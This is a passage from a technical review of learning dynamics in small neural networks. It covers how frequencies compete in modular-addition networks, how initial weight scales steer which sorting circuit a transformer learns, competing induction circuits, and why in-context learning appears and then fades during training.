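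They fitted the system only to the first 1,000 steps, because after that the gradient on the embedding was close to zero and weight decay dominated. They report how well the equations describe the runs used to fit the coefficients, but report no test on other runs. The fit therefore summarizes what happened in a run but does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

Dropping the products also removes the feature that could explain why runs differ. Take two competitors that obey these equations:

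dx/dt = x(1 − x − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y − 2x)

Whichever of x and y starts ahead rises to 1, and the other falls to 0. A small initial difference therefore decides between two stable outcomes, as in symmetry breaking. A linear system cannot do this. If its signals settle at a stable equilibrium, they settle at −A⁻¹b, which doesn't depend on their starting values. Such a system would produce the same survivors in every run unless the coefficients differed, and the researchers knew the coefficients only after training.

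The individual coefficients are also weak evidence of cooperation or competition. Most of the 29 signals shrink together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate one frequency's influence from another's. A direct test would enlarge one circle partway through training and measure how the other circles respond.

### Why one circle is not enough

The circles' combined performance on the task is better evidence that they cooperate. A network with a single circle has only a small margin between neighboring answers. It can compensate by multiplying all its scores by a large factor, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

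Adding up the Clock scores of several circles shows how much they reduce this need. The table gives the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the total strength the circles need to make the right answer 100 times as probable as that wrong answer.

| Frequencies, for p = 59 | Margin | Total strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0057 | 813 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.028 | 326 |
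| 1 and 9 | 0.34 | 27 |
| 1, 9 and 15 | 1.17 | 12 |

The choice of the second circle matters because frequencies 1 and 2 both place 5 near 6, while frequency 9 places them 55 degrees apart. A circle's value therefore depends on which others are present, so a forecast that scores each frequency separately leaves out part of the competition between frequencies.

Ding and colleagues tested how few circles a network could use. They trained a network normally and identified its strongest final frequencies. They then returned to the initial embedding, deleted every frequency except the ones they wanted to test, and trained again.

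When only the strongest of the final frequencies was left, training went poorly, several deleted frequencies came back, and the network ended with four circles. With the two strongest left, the network reached a loss of about 0.0000001 using just those two, and its test loss fell sooner than in the original run. With one or two randomly chosen frequencies left, training again went poorly, and the network ended with at least three circles. No network in their experiments ended with a single circle.

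A good pair of frequencies is therefore enough, although most networks learn more than two. Ding and colleagues conclude that the survivors are not arbitrary. The two strongest final frequencies probably had above-average initial signals, but they may also have formed an unusually good combination. For p = 59 there are 406 pairs, which fall into 14 types, and relabelling cannot turn a pair of one type into a pair of another. Comparing pairs of the same type with different initial strengths, and pairs of equal initial strength but different types, would show which factor matters more.

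### When frequencies begin to interact

He and colleagues found that frequencies grow independently early in training. This is compatible with later competition, because their result applies while the weights are so small that every answer has a probability close to 1/p. With cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss used in both studies, the gradient depends on how far the probability of the right answer falls short of 1. For p = 59, that shortfall starts at 0.98 for every pair of inputs. As long as it barely changes, the growth of one frequency does not affect the gradient for another.

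Once the leading circles make the right answer probable, they weaken the push on all the others, as the leading neurons do in Pinson's theory. When the right answer has a probability of 99%, the shortfall is 0.01, about a hundredth of its initial value. Weight decay continues at the same rate, so it can shrink a circle that is still small by then faster than the push grows it.

The networks of Ding and colleagues probably never went through an independent stage. Their initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, so a neuron in the first hidden layer, which sums 256 products, typically gets a total of around 16 in size. The scores therefore start far from zero, and frequencies can interact from the first step. This means the two studies describe different starting conditions as well as different stages of training.

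Only some of these steps have direct support. He et al. derived the early independence for squared activations and tiny weights. Ding et al. observed that the gradient on the embedding peaked around step 100 and nearly vanished after step 1,000, and that more weight decay left fewer circles. The claim that the leading circles eliminate the others by reducing the error is an inference from the form of the loss. Nobody has tested it in these networks, for example by removing a leading circle at step 500 to see whether a fading one recovers.

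Two later papers question parts of the single-neuron account. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes He and colleagues for describing the weights as waves from the outset, and raises the question of why waves of different frequencies are nearly independent. According to *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency.

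### Theories of interacting features

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training examples using the hidden neurons' random responses. Each hidden neuron then learns independently from the remaining error. In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect one another.

In the independent stage, each neuron climbs an energy function, which measures how closely its responses match the correct answers. For an odd modulus M and squared activations, each peak of this function corresponds to a single frequency. All the peaks have the same height, M/16, so the function favors no frequency, and the peak a neuron reaches depends on where it starts. For an even modulus, the one exception is the frequency M/2, which puts even and odd numbers at opposite points and has a peak twice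 as high.

Tian derives two effects for the interactive stage. Neurons with similar responses push each other apart, because the gradient for one neuron partly subtracts what the other already contributes. And when the network has learned only some frequencies, the energy function changes so that its only peaks are at the missing ones. Both effects favor a network that contains every frequency, but most frequencies disappeared in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

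Wide networks in which each neuron has its own input weights do behave this way. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), a network of 1,024 neurons trained on every pair of numbers modulo 15 had nearly the same number of neurons at each frequency. This may not require interactions between neurons. In Tian's experiment with M = 71 and 2,048 neurons, the neurons' responses stayed almost uncorrelated throughout training, and that many neurons would cover all 35 frequencies even if each settled on a frequency independently.

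Interactions matter more when neurons are scarce. If each neuron settles on one of 29 frequencies at random, it takes about 115 neurons on average to cover them all. Muon is a training method that strengthens the weaker directions of each update. Tian shows in a simplified model that it steers later neurons away from frequencies that earlier ones have learned, so in the best case 29 neurons are enough. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also finds that the learning rule affects how widely a network spreads its reliance across frequencies. With p = 31, the reference network and a network trained with an "equalized" rule both relied on their leading frequencies, but the equalized network spread its reliance over more of them.

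Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derive the order in which frequencies appear. They assume very small initial weights, so most neurons start out dormant, contributing almost nothing to the output. Each dormant neuron independently turns toward the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When a neuron grows large enough to affect the output, the active neurons adjust together to lower the loss, and the dormant ones then respond to the new remaining error.

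When the input contains some frequencies more strongly than others, this theory predicts that the network will learn the stronger ones first. The minimum waiting time for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength multiplies that minimum by eight if everything else is equal. In one test with p = 20, the researchers represented each number by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The usual input gives each number its own label, which makes all the strengths equal. The formula then doesn't favor any frequency, although a simulation from a run's actual initial weights might still give the order for that run.

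Neither theory predicts that only a few frequencies survive, and a likely reason is that both use squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error is lowest when the right answer scores exactly 1 and every other answer scores 0. Once the average is removed, this target contains all the frequencies equally, so learning one doesn't reduce the need for the others. By the formula of Kunin and colleagues, a network with four of the 29 frequencies would still have 86% of its original loss. Cross-entropy only requires the right answer to score far enough above the rest, so three frequencies can bring the loss close to zero.

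The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues' networks also used cross-entropy and kept every frequency. Those networks had no shared trained embedding, and the theory describes a setting without weight decay. Training Ding and colleagues' networks with squared error and counting the surviving circles would show how much the loss contributes.

The work of Kunin and colleagues might still help explain why initial signals matter there. A random embedding is also an input in which some frequencies are slightly stronger than others. A signal 18% above average corresponds to a strength about 9% above average, which would shorten the minimum waiting time by about a fifth. That would be a modest lead, consistent with the frequency with the strongest initial signal often losing. But the calculation is only suggestive, because the theory assumes a fixed input with a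 regular pattern, while this embedding is irregular and changes throughout training.

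## How initial weights decide between circuits in transformers

In modular addition, most of the competition is between frequencies, and relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other. Transformers trained on other tasks reach solutions that relabelling can't turn into one another. These solutions use different layers, and some fail on inputs that others handle. In these experiments, researchers have found it easier to control which solution a transformer reaches than to predict it.

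### Two ways to sort a list

In the sorting task of Gatmiry and colleagues, the network receives a list of sixteen different whole numbers followed by a separator symbol, then outputs the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. After outputting 31, for example, it must find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 31. The network has two attention layers, each followed by a small feedforward network, although one layer is in principle enough for this task.

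Removing the second attention layer left the share of lists sorted correctly near 100% in some networks and reduced it to near 0% in the others, with almost no networks in between. Removing the first attention layer reduced the share to zero in every network. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that still sort correctly without the second layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

In a single-stage network, most of the attention usually goes to the correct next number, but some goes to slightly larger ones, so the attention layer passes on a mixture of candidates. The network often answers correctly even when a wrong number receives the most attention, so the experimenters suggest that the feedforward networks pick the right number out of the mixture.

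In a two-stage network, the first layer helps to determine the answer when the gap between the current number and the next one in the list is small, and the second layer determines it when the gap is large. Experimenters tested this by forcing the attention in 23 two-stage networks onto a number they chose. When they did this in the second layer, the network nearly always wrote the chosen number, whatever the gap. When they did it in the first layer, without changing what the second received, the effect at a gap of 1 was strong in some networks and weak in others, and by a gap of 20 it had almost disappeared.

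At intermediate gaps, the first layer's attention also seems to guide where the second layer attends. In one test, the current number was 250 and the experimenters forced the first layer's attention onto various larger numbers. The second layer's attention then usually peaked between 250 and the chosen number. A limited search range would make the second layer's task easier, and at ordinary gaps its attention peaked on the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer.

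### Why longer lists separate the two solutions

The single-stage networks fail on longer lists, where the numbers lie closer together. If a list contains K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 4 for a list of 64. A list of 256 contains every number, so all its gaps are 1.

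Longer lists also put more candidates near the right answer. At the training length, the first attention layer of a single-stage network gives more than 4% of its attention to each of about 3.6 numbers. When the list is eight times as long, the count rises to 8.7. In the first layer of a two-stage network, it rises from about 1.5 to 3.1.

Lists of consecutive integers are a more direct test. Among networks trained on lists of 32 numbers, the single-stage ones got 89% of the numbers right on a fully consecutive list, and the two-stage ones got 100%. Such a list should appear about once in 10³⁹ training examples, so the two-stage networks can't have memorized it. Single-stage networks also scored 100% when trained on lists of 64 numbers, where small gaps are more common.

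When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights), single-stage networks sorted long lists well, so using one attention layer does not by itself cause the failure on long lists. Using both layers doesn't guarantee success either, since none of the two-stage networks trained on lists of four numbers sorted the longest lists perfectly. The two-stage networks whose first layer attended more to the input list at gaps of 1 did better, with a correlation of 0.77. The label "single-stage" or "two-stage" is therefore not enough to predict how a network will handle long lists, except in settings where experiments have already linked the label to the behavior.

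### Finding a minimum and making change

In the minimum-finding task, the single-stage networks do better than the two-stage networks on long lists. The two-stage networks get worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. The single-stage networks have more trouble with repeated numbers, which this task allows. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of scores, so the minimum outweighs n copies of the second-smallest number only if its score is higher by more than ln n, or about 2.1 for eight copies. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that a second layer helps to produce such differences, but that in long lists this advantage matters less than the crowding near the minimum. They did not analyze these networks as closely as the sorting networks.

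In a third task, the network makes change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 9, 5 and 2 and a target of 16, it has to write the remainders 7, 2 and 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker. Reliance on the second layer also varied more continuously, so classifying each network as relying on it or not would hide much of the difference between runs.

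For both tasks, the experimenters chose the scale of the initial weights so that the two kinds of solution would be about equally common. The even split therefore cannot serve as a base rate for predictions in other settings.

### Steering the outcome with the scale of each layer

Gatmiry and colleagues also found a way to choose which sorting solution a network learns. They drew the initial weights of both layers at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, then raised the standard deviation slightly in one layer. They trained 100 seeds per setting on lists of sixteen numbers between 1 and 128.

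| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

The two-stage solution appeared in none of 100 seeds when the first layer's scale was increased by 20%, and in all 100 when the second layer's scale was increased by 30%. With this many seeds, the true rate of exceptions in either setting could still be as high as about 3%.

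The proposed explanation is that a layer with larger initial weights receives larger gradients and so develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second contributes anything, the error is already small and leaves little training signal for the second layer. Consistent with this, the second attention layer of single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network is about to output. But this was observed in fully trained networks, so it does not show which layer developed first. Removing each layer at many points during training would test the timing directly.

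Steered networks mostly behaved like ordinary networks of the same type, with one exception. When the second layer started at 0.013, some networks relied on it too heavily, divided the work between the layers less clearly and did worse on long lists.

The method also partly worked on four-layer networks. With equal initial scales, none of 50 seeds produced a network that could run on its first attention layer alone. Halving the initial scale of the other three layers produced 14 such networks from the same seeds.

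Other settings also affect how likely a network is to be single-stage or two-stage. With numbers up to 64, nearly all the networks were single-stage, and with numbers up to 512, most were two-stage. With numbers up to 256, every network with 32-dimensional embeddings was two-stage and every network with 80-dimensional embeddings was single-stage. At 60 to 62 dimensions, the two types were about equally likely. Gatmiry and colleagues interpret both patterns to mean that networks use the second layer when the task is hard relative to their capacity.

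Changing the scale of both layers together had a less orderly effect. Large scales almost always led to single-stage networks, but some intermediate scales favored one solution and some the other. For very small scales, the paper's text reports an even split, while a figure caption reports mostly single-stage networks. A forecaster can't safely interpolate between scales here and would have to measure the base rate at the exact scale in question.

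### Scale in an earlier experiment on reasoning

An earlier study linked the overall scale of the initial weights to the kind of solution a transformer learns. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to apply two instructions in a row to a number. Instruction 1 meant "add 5", 2 meant "add 1", 3 meant "subtract 2" and 4 meant "subtract 8".

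Of the sixteen ordered pairs of instructions, fourteen followed these rules in training. For the pair (3, 4), the experimenters taught the network to subtract 6 instead of 10. They held out the pair (4, 3) as the test. Starting from 50, a network outputs 40 if it applies each instruction separately and 44 if it treats (4, 3) as the same as (3, 4).

Networks with small initial weights tended to answer 40, and those with larger ones tended to answer 44. Deep networks with still larger weights did poorly even on pairs from training. Zhang and colleagues appeal to simplicity bias, arguing that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually and so learns the simplest set of rules that fits the data. Four separate instructions are easier to learn than the ten pairs they form when order doesn't matter. The networks that answered 44 merged the two instructions in their first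 layer before applying them to the number.

They call the first solution reasoning and the second memorizing, but those names are too strong, because the only training examples that combine instructions 3 and 4 show a result of −6. This makes 44 a reasonable generalization to the unseen pair too.

The method may also make the effect of scale look cleaner than it is in a typical run. For each seed, scale and depth, the experimenters trained networks with nine step sizes and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately, then averaged over three seeds. The resulting map shows which solutions a network can reach with a favorable step size, but not what share of runs reach each one. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, a larger transformer, over four runs per setting.

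Both studies show that the scale of the initial weights can determine the solution, but they don't support a single rule such as "smaller weights give better generalization". In sorting, the balance between the layers had a clear effect, but the overall scale did not.

### Why control over the outcome is not a forecast

Gatmiry and colleagues showed that relative scale affects which solution a network learns by changing a layer's scale and observing a different outcome. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation among ordinary runs would be. In the altered runs, anyone who knows that the second layer started at a scale of 0.013 can also predict a two-stage network and almost always be right.

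The experiment is much less informative about the runs with equal scales, of which 26 became two-stage and 74 single-stage. Always guessing "single-stage" is right for 74% of these runs, and the paper gives no rule that predicts the outcome more accurately from the initial weights.

Relative scale is unlikely to explain why 26 runs became two-stage and the other 74 did not, because it hardly varies between ordinary seeds. A typical layer with 64-dimensional embeddings has about 49,000 random weights, so their actual standard deviation usually differs from the intended value by about 0.3%. Two layers with an intended scale of 0.01 would then differ by about 0.00005. If the two-stage share rises evenly from 26% to 100% as the second layer's lead grows from 0 to 0.003, a lead of 0.00005 raises a run's chance of becoming two-stage by only about one percentage point. The difference between the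 two groups probably comes from a finer pattern in the weights.

One way to locate that pattern is to combine the first layer's initial weights from a seed that led to a single-stage network with the second layer's from a seed that led to a two-stage network, then train the combination with the same data order. If the outcome usually followed one of the layers, the search for a predictor could focus on that layer. The best setting would be 60 to 62 dimensions, where the base rate is no help in predicting the outcome. The label is also stable there. When Gatmiry and colleagues reclassified the networks in their study of embedding size after 100,000 steps instead of 60,000, none had switched solutions, although 16 of 775 had stopped solving the task.

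Initial weights leave lasting traces in trained transformers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) presents SeedPrint, a method that can tell apart models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. This does not show that the traces affect which algorithm a model learns, since two networks could carry different traces and still sort in the same way. The paper also does not model how training turns the initial biases into learned behavior.

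### Three possible induction circuits

In a smaller system, researchers can trace how the initial weights lead to the circuit that training selects. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues studied induction heads, which complete patterns that occurred earlier in the input. If the input contains "a b" and later ends with "a", an induction head predicts "b".

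This takes attention in two layers. In the earlier layer, each position records the symbol just before it, so the position that holds "b" also records that "a" came before. In the later layer, the final position, which holds "a", attends to the position whose record matches its own symbol and copies the "b" held there. The output layer then turns the copied symbol into a prediction.

In the three-layer networks mentioned earlier, which have one attention head per layer, the three competing circuits are induction heads that use different pairs of layers. Musat and colleagues describe each circuit by the strengths of three parts:

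| Layers used | Recording the previous symbol | Matching the record | Reading out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α, in layer 1 | β, in layer 2 | γ, from layer 2 |
| 1 and 3 | α, in layer 1 | β′, in layer 3 | γ′, from layer 3 |
| 2 and 3 | α′, in layer 2 | β″, in layer 3 | γ′, from layer 3 |

The three circuits have seven distinct parts between them, so seven numbers describe how far each circuit has developed. By comparison, the network has about 200,000 adjustable weights.

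A symmetry argument justifies replacing the weights with so few numbers. The task doesn't change if the symbols are renamed consistently, or if a pair of symbols moves to a different place in the input. The average gradient has the same symmetries, so it can't favor any particular symbol or position. It can only strengthen or weaken general operations, such as "attend to the previous position" or "look for a matching symbol". If a network's weights start out as a combination of such operations, gradient descent keeps them that way, so Musat and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an invariant manifold.

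The manifold has one coordinate for each operation, which makes 28 for a two-layer network and 100 for a three-layer network. In a two-layer network trained without restrictions, only four of the 28 grew appreciably. Three of them formed the induction head, and the fourth stored fixed associations between symbols. Keeping only the three induction coordinates gave 75% accuracy on the patterns that require an induction head, compared with 77% for the full network.

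The proof assumes a simplified transformer with only attention layers, orthogonal symbol embeddings, and heads whose output directions stay fixed during training. The theorem describes the average gradient over all possible data, while real training uses small batches. An ordinary random start lies outside the manifold. Musat and colleagues saw training move networks toward the manifold in their experiments, but they did not prove that this happens.

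### A map from starting strengths to winners

To map which circuit wins, the experimenters started several thousand runs with random values between 0 and 0.6 for β and β″ and zero for all the other coordinates. After every training step, they removed any change outside the seven coordinates. They counted as the winner the circuit that had the lowest loss when they deleted the other two, and plotted the winner against the two starting values.

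A large β″ favored the circuit in layers 2 and 3, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both values to be large. The map also shows that the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large β, although β belongs to another circuit.

The shared part α may let a circuit benefit from a coordinate that it doesn't contain. An induction head works only if all its parts do, so the gradient on each part depends on how strong the others are. A large β should therefore make α grow faster, which should help the circuit in layers 1 and 3 because it also needs α. This is an inference from the structure of the circuits, but it fits the account of Musat and colleagues, who describe the two circuits that use layer 1 as cooperating.

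Circuits that share a part can still compete. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 and the circuit in layers 2 and 3 share γ′, but they compete because each needs the attention in layer 3 to match a different record. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 competes with the circuit in layers 2 and 3 over layer 2, which the first uses for matching and the second for recording. The two cooperating circuits match in different layers, so they don't interfere with each other.

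On the map, the boundaries between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and each of its rivals are sharp, so a slight change in the starting values can change which circuit wins. There is no sharp boundary between the two cooperating circuits, and similar starting values can lead to either. In some of these cases, the difference may be due to the runs being trained on different random batches. It may also be because a network can develop both circuits to some extent but is always classified by only one.

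With a sharp boundary, a rough estimate of β and β″ would be enough to predict which circuit will win, except close to the boundary, where even a small measurement error would make the forecast unreliable. In the mixed region, a forecaster who knows only these two values can give probabilities but can't predict the winner with confidence.

Musat and colleagues cautiously describe the winning circuit as complex to predict. The map predicts more than the simple rule that a circuit wins if its parts start large, but only for runs in which the experimenters set 98 of the 100 coordinates to zero and confined training to seven. An ordinary random start has small values in all the coordinates and a great deal of weight outside the manifold. An experimenter could test the approach on such starts by computing their seven coordinates, simulating the restricted training from there, and comparing the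 predicted winners with those of unrestricted runs.

### Two ways to keep track of changes

The order of the training data can also produce such differences. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements, giving the new order after each one. The transformers learned two different solutions, and both appeared even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data.

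In the associative solution, the network combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. The span covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. In the parity-associative solution, the network first computes parity. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, so the network can compute whether the total is even or odd by counting the odd rearrangements. With three objects, parity rules out three of the six possible orders. The network then determines which of the remaining orders is correct by combining spans, much as in the associative solution.

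Networks with the associative solution usually generalized better to sequences longer than those in training. As sequences got longer, the parity-associative networks lost accuracy on the exact order before they lost accuracy on the parity, so they could get the parity right and the order wrong.

Li and colleagues found that the type of network and its pretraining strongly affected how likely it was to learn each solution, while its size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative solutions, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended toward the associative solution if they were pretrained and toward the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

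Training a network on a preliminary task could change which solution it learned. Networks that first learned to predict only the parity later learned the parity-associative solution, including pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the associative one. Randomly initialized networks that first learned to predict the next symbol in sequences with a certain statistical structure always learned the associative solution. Predicting random symbols first did not change how often networks learned each solution, so the extra training alone was not responsible. Like the scaling of layers in the sorting networks, these interventions let a researcher control the solution, but they don't predict which one a network will learn without intervention.

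In unmodified runs, Li and colleagues report an early sign of which solution a network will learn. Networks that end up with the parity-associative solution first learn the parity of the whole sequence and only later the exact order, while the others learn both together. In a small experiment with gradually longer sequences, all five networks handled the first 25 rearrangements equally well, and the difference between the solutions appeared when training moved on to 50.

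Because the sign appears so early, they classified the networks in their later experiments after 10,000 steps, about 7% of the standard training, using accuracy at different sequence lengths. They don't report how often these early labels matched a full analysis of the finished network. Gatmiry and colleagues list reliable early prediction as an open question for sorting. Their networks would be well suited to testing it, because removing the second attention layer at the end of training gives a clear label that doesn't depend on the early measurements.

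## How strategies compete and help one another during training

Gatmiry and colleagues checked their sorting networks again after further training and found that none had switched from one solution to the other. On some tasks, however, networks routinely learn one way of answering, use it for millions of examples and then replace it with another. A forecast for such a run must specify a training step as well as an algorithm.

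Most of the evidence concerns two ways a transformer can use information. With in-context learning, it works out the answer from examples in its input. Given "blick = 4, dax = 7, blick =", it can answer 4 even if neither word appeared in training. With in-weights learning, it relies on associations stored in its weights during training, such as the one between France and Paris. Papers on this subject usually call the competing algorithms strategies.

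### A strategy that appears and then disappears

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) built a task that allows both strategies. The data are handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings of each, and every class has a fixed label. A training sequence contains two labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one, the query, which shows the same character as one of the first two. The network has to give the query's label, which it can either copy from the matching example or recall from training. The network is a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward layers.

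Both strategies give the right answer on training sequences, so the experimenters used altered sequences to tell them apart.

| Test | Change to the sequence | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | 0 and 1 replace the usual labels | Using the pairings in the input |
| In-weights | Neither the query's character nor its label appears among the examples | Recalling the label from training |
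| Hybrid | The right label appears, but beside a different character | Recalling which of the two labels belongs to the query |
| Swapped labels | The two examples exchange labels | 100% means the network follows the input, 0% that it follows stored associations |

In-context learning appeared early. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network showed signs of both strategies. On the swapped-labels test, it first followed the input and later the stored associations. In-context learning then faded. Some of the same researchers had reported this effect, called transience, in larger transformers in 2023.

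The strategy that replaced it was a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network used the labels in the input as a list of candidates and its stored associations to choose between them. When the right label was present but beside the wrong character, the network preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the input, the network named it only 0.08% of the time, even after a much longer run, compared with 0.008% by chance.

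### Two strategies that share a layer

In-context learning on this task uses induction heads, the two-layer circuits that Musat and colleagues studied. The first layer records each drawing at the position of the label that follows it, and the second copies the label whose drawing matches the query.

When the hybrid strategy took over, the second layer hardly changed, but in the first layer the label positions began attending to themselves instead of to the drawings before them. Singh and colleagues think the first layer then supplies a stored representation of the typical character for each label, which the second layer compares with the query as before. They could not verify this directly, but they did show that the second layer is interchangeable between stages of training. When they inserted the second layer from the end of training into the network at each earlier stage, the combined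 network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that stage, except during an initial period. Combining the first layer from one stage with second layers from later stages also left the behavior as it was at the first layer's stage.

The shared layer helps explain why in-context learning forms at all, even though the network later loses it. In another experiment, the characters received new labels in every sequence, so only in-context learning could work. Networks trained from scratch on these data got stuck on a long plateau, but networks that started with the finished second layer from the ordinary run, held fixed, learned quickly. So in-context learning formed more easily when the data also allowed the hybrid strategy than when in-context learning was the only option.

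The ordinary run had passed through an in-context phase, which might have left traces in its second layer. To rule this out, the experimenters trained a network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and took its second layer at various stages of training. Layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences allowed in-context learning to form, but earlier ones did not, and neither did later ones, probably because they had become too specialized.

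The hybrid strategy doesn't need the same help. When the experimenters prevented the first layer from attending to the previous position, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid strategy developed almost as fast as usual.

In-context learning also appears only if the hybrid strategy develops slowly. When a network that had trained only on hybrid sequences was switched to the ordinary data, in-context learning appeared for a while if the hybrid strategy was still immature, but never if that strategy was fully formed. It also did not appear in networks trained from scratch on 1,600 classes with five drawings each, probably because they had less to memorize and formed the hybrid strategy too quickly.

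### A mathematical model of the takeover

Singh and colleagues reproduced this sequence of events with gradient descent on just four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred lists are fixed targets. The symbol ⊗ gives an array of every product of one number from each list, so a⊗b⊗c matches its target only if all three lists are right together. The expression ‖…‖² is the sum of an array's squared entries. The first factor contains the error of in-context learning, and the second is the error of the hybrid strategy. Both errors depend on b and c, which represent the transformer's second layer. The lists a and d represent the two competing uses of the first layer, and the last term penalizes having both.

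In the main simulation, μ and α were both 0.1. If the lists are scaled so that every product of targets has size 1, the loss takes these values:

| What the lists have learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all zero) | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only (d is zero) | 0.1 |
| Both strategies | 0.1 |
| Hybrid strategy only (a is zero) | 0 |

The hybrid strategy has the advantage in the end because in-context learning alone can't reduce the loss below the constant μ, but in-context learning is faster. The list d is slower to learn than the others because it contains 160 numbers and they contain only 20.

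In-context learning therefore forms first, and the loss drops to about 0.1. The slope that pushes d toward its target is proportional to the first factor, which is now about μ instead of zero, so d keeps growing slowly. As d grows, the error of the hybrid strategy falls. The slope that holds a at its target is proportional to that error, so it weakens, and the penalty for having both lists begins to shrink a. The error of in-context learning then rises, which makes d grow faster. This continues until a is zero and d has reached its target.

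The model also produced a brief rise in the hybrid strategy's error when in-context learning was nearly complete, after which the error fell permanently. The researchers had not looked for this rise, but they found the same one when they went back to the transformer's loss curves.

### Making in-context learning last

If μ is zero, the takeover never starts. Once in-context learning is complete, the first factor becomes zero, so nothing pushes d toward its target. The model therefore predicts that in-context learning will last if it forms first and can reach as low a loss as the hybrid strategy.

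The hybrid strategy has an advantage because it matches the query to a fixed label, while in-context learning has to match it to a different drawing of the same character, which changes from sequence to sequence. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues made the matching example identical to the query. They kept 20 drawings per class so that the stored associations were no easier to learn. With this change, in-context learning persisted, and accuracy on the swapped-labels test approached 100%.

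They repeated the test on twelve-layer transformers with feedforward networks, using eight examples per sequence, three of which matched the query. In-context learning showed no sign of declining. This is weaker evidence, because in-context learning had not completely faded in these larger models by the end of training even without matching.

The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but the researchers chose μ by hand and never estimated it for a real network. Identical drawings may also help the network learn in-context learning faster, so the experiment doesn't isolate the final advantage that μ represents.

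### Four ways to continue a random sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) had already described transience as a competition between algorithms. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, and each network trained on a fixed collection of between 4 and 2,048 chains. The network had to predict the next state without knowing which chain had produced the sequence.

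It can do this by inference, estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone, or by retrieval, using the sequence to identify a likely training chain and recalling that chain's probabilities. Either method can use counts of single states or of neighboring pairs, which makes four algorithms. Inference from pairs, for example, uses the formula

probability that j follows i = (1 + times j has followed i) ÷ (10 + times i has occurred)

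If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 has followed it 9 times, the estimate is 10/30, or one third. This method works equally well on chains the network has never seen. Retrieval from pairs is more accurate on training chains but does badly on new ones.

Park and colleagues described each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, with positive weights that add up to 1. They fitted the weights separately for each number of chains and training step they examined, and the fits were almost perfect. In networks trained on 64 chains, most of the weight moved from inference with single states to inference with pairs, and then slowly to retrieval with pairs.

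Park and colleagues then used these weights, fitted only on training chains, to predict performance on new chains. The predicted curves followed both the sudden improvement when inference from pairs appeared and the later decline as retrieval replaced it. The paper shows this agreement in plots but does not summarize it in one score.

The method shows what a network is doing at a given step, but it can't predict the next one because each new step or number of chains needs a new fit. Its weights also don't carry over to other architectures. When Park and colleagues made the embeddings four times wider and kept the total computation the same, inference from pairs appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, sixteen times as many as before.

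### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate fits with a single formula. The paper studied three kinds of task: predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, fitting a straight-line relationship, and classifying items. In the urn task, which is the simplest, the balls in each sequence come from one of a fixed set of urns. A memorizing strategy assumes the urn is one of those used in training, while a generalizing strategy assumes it could be any urn of the same general kind.

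The formula gives the share of the memorizing strategy in the network's predictions as 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ·N^(1−α)·(L_G − L_M) − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

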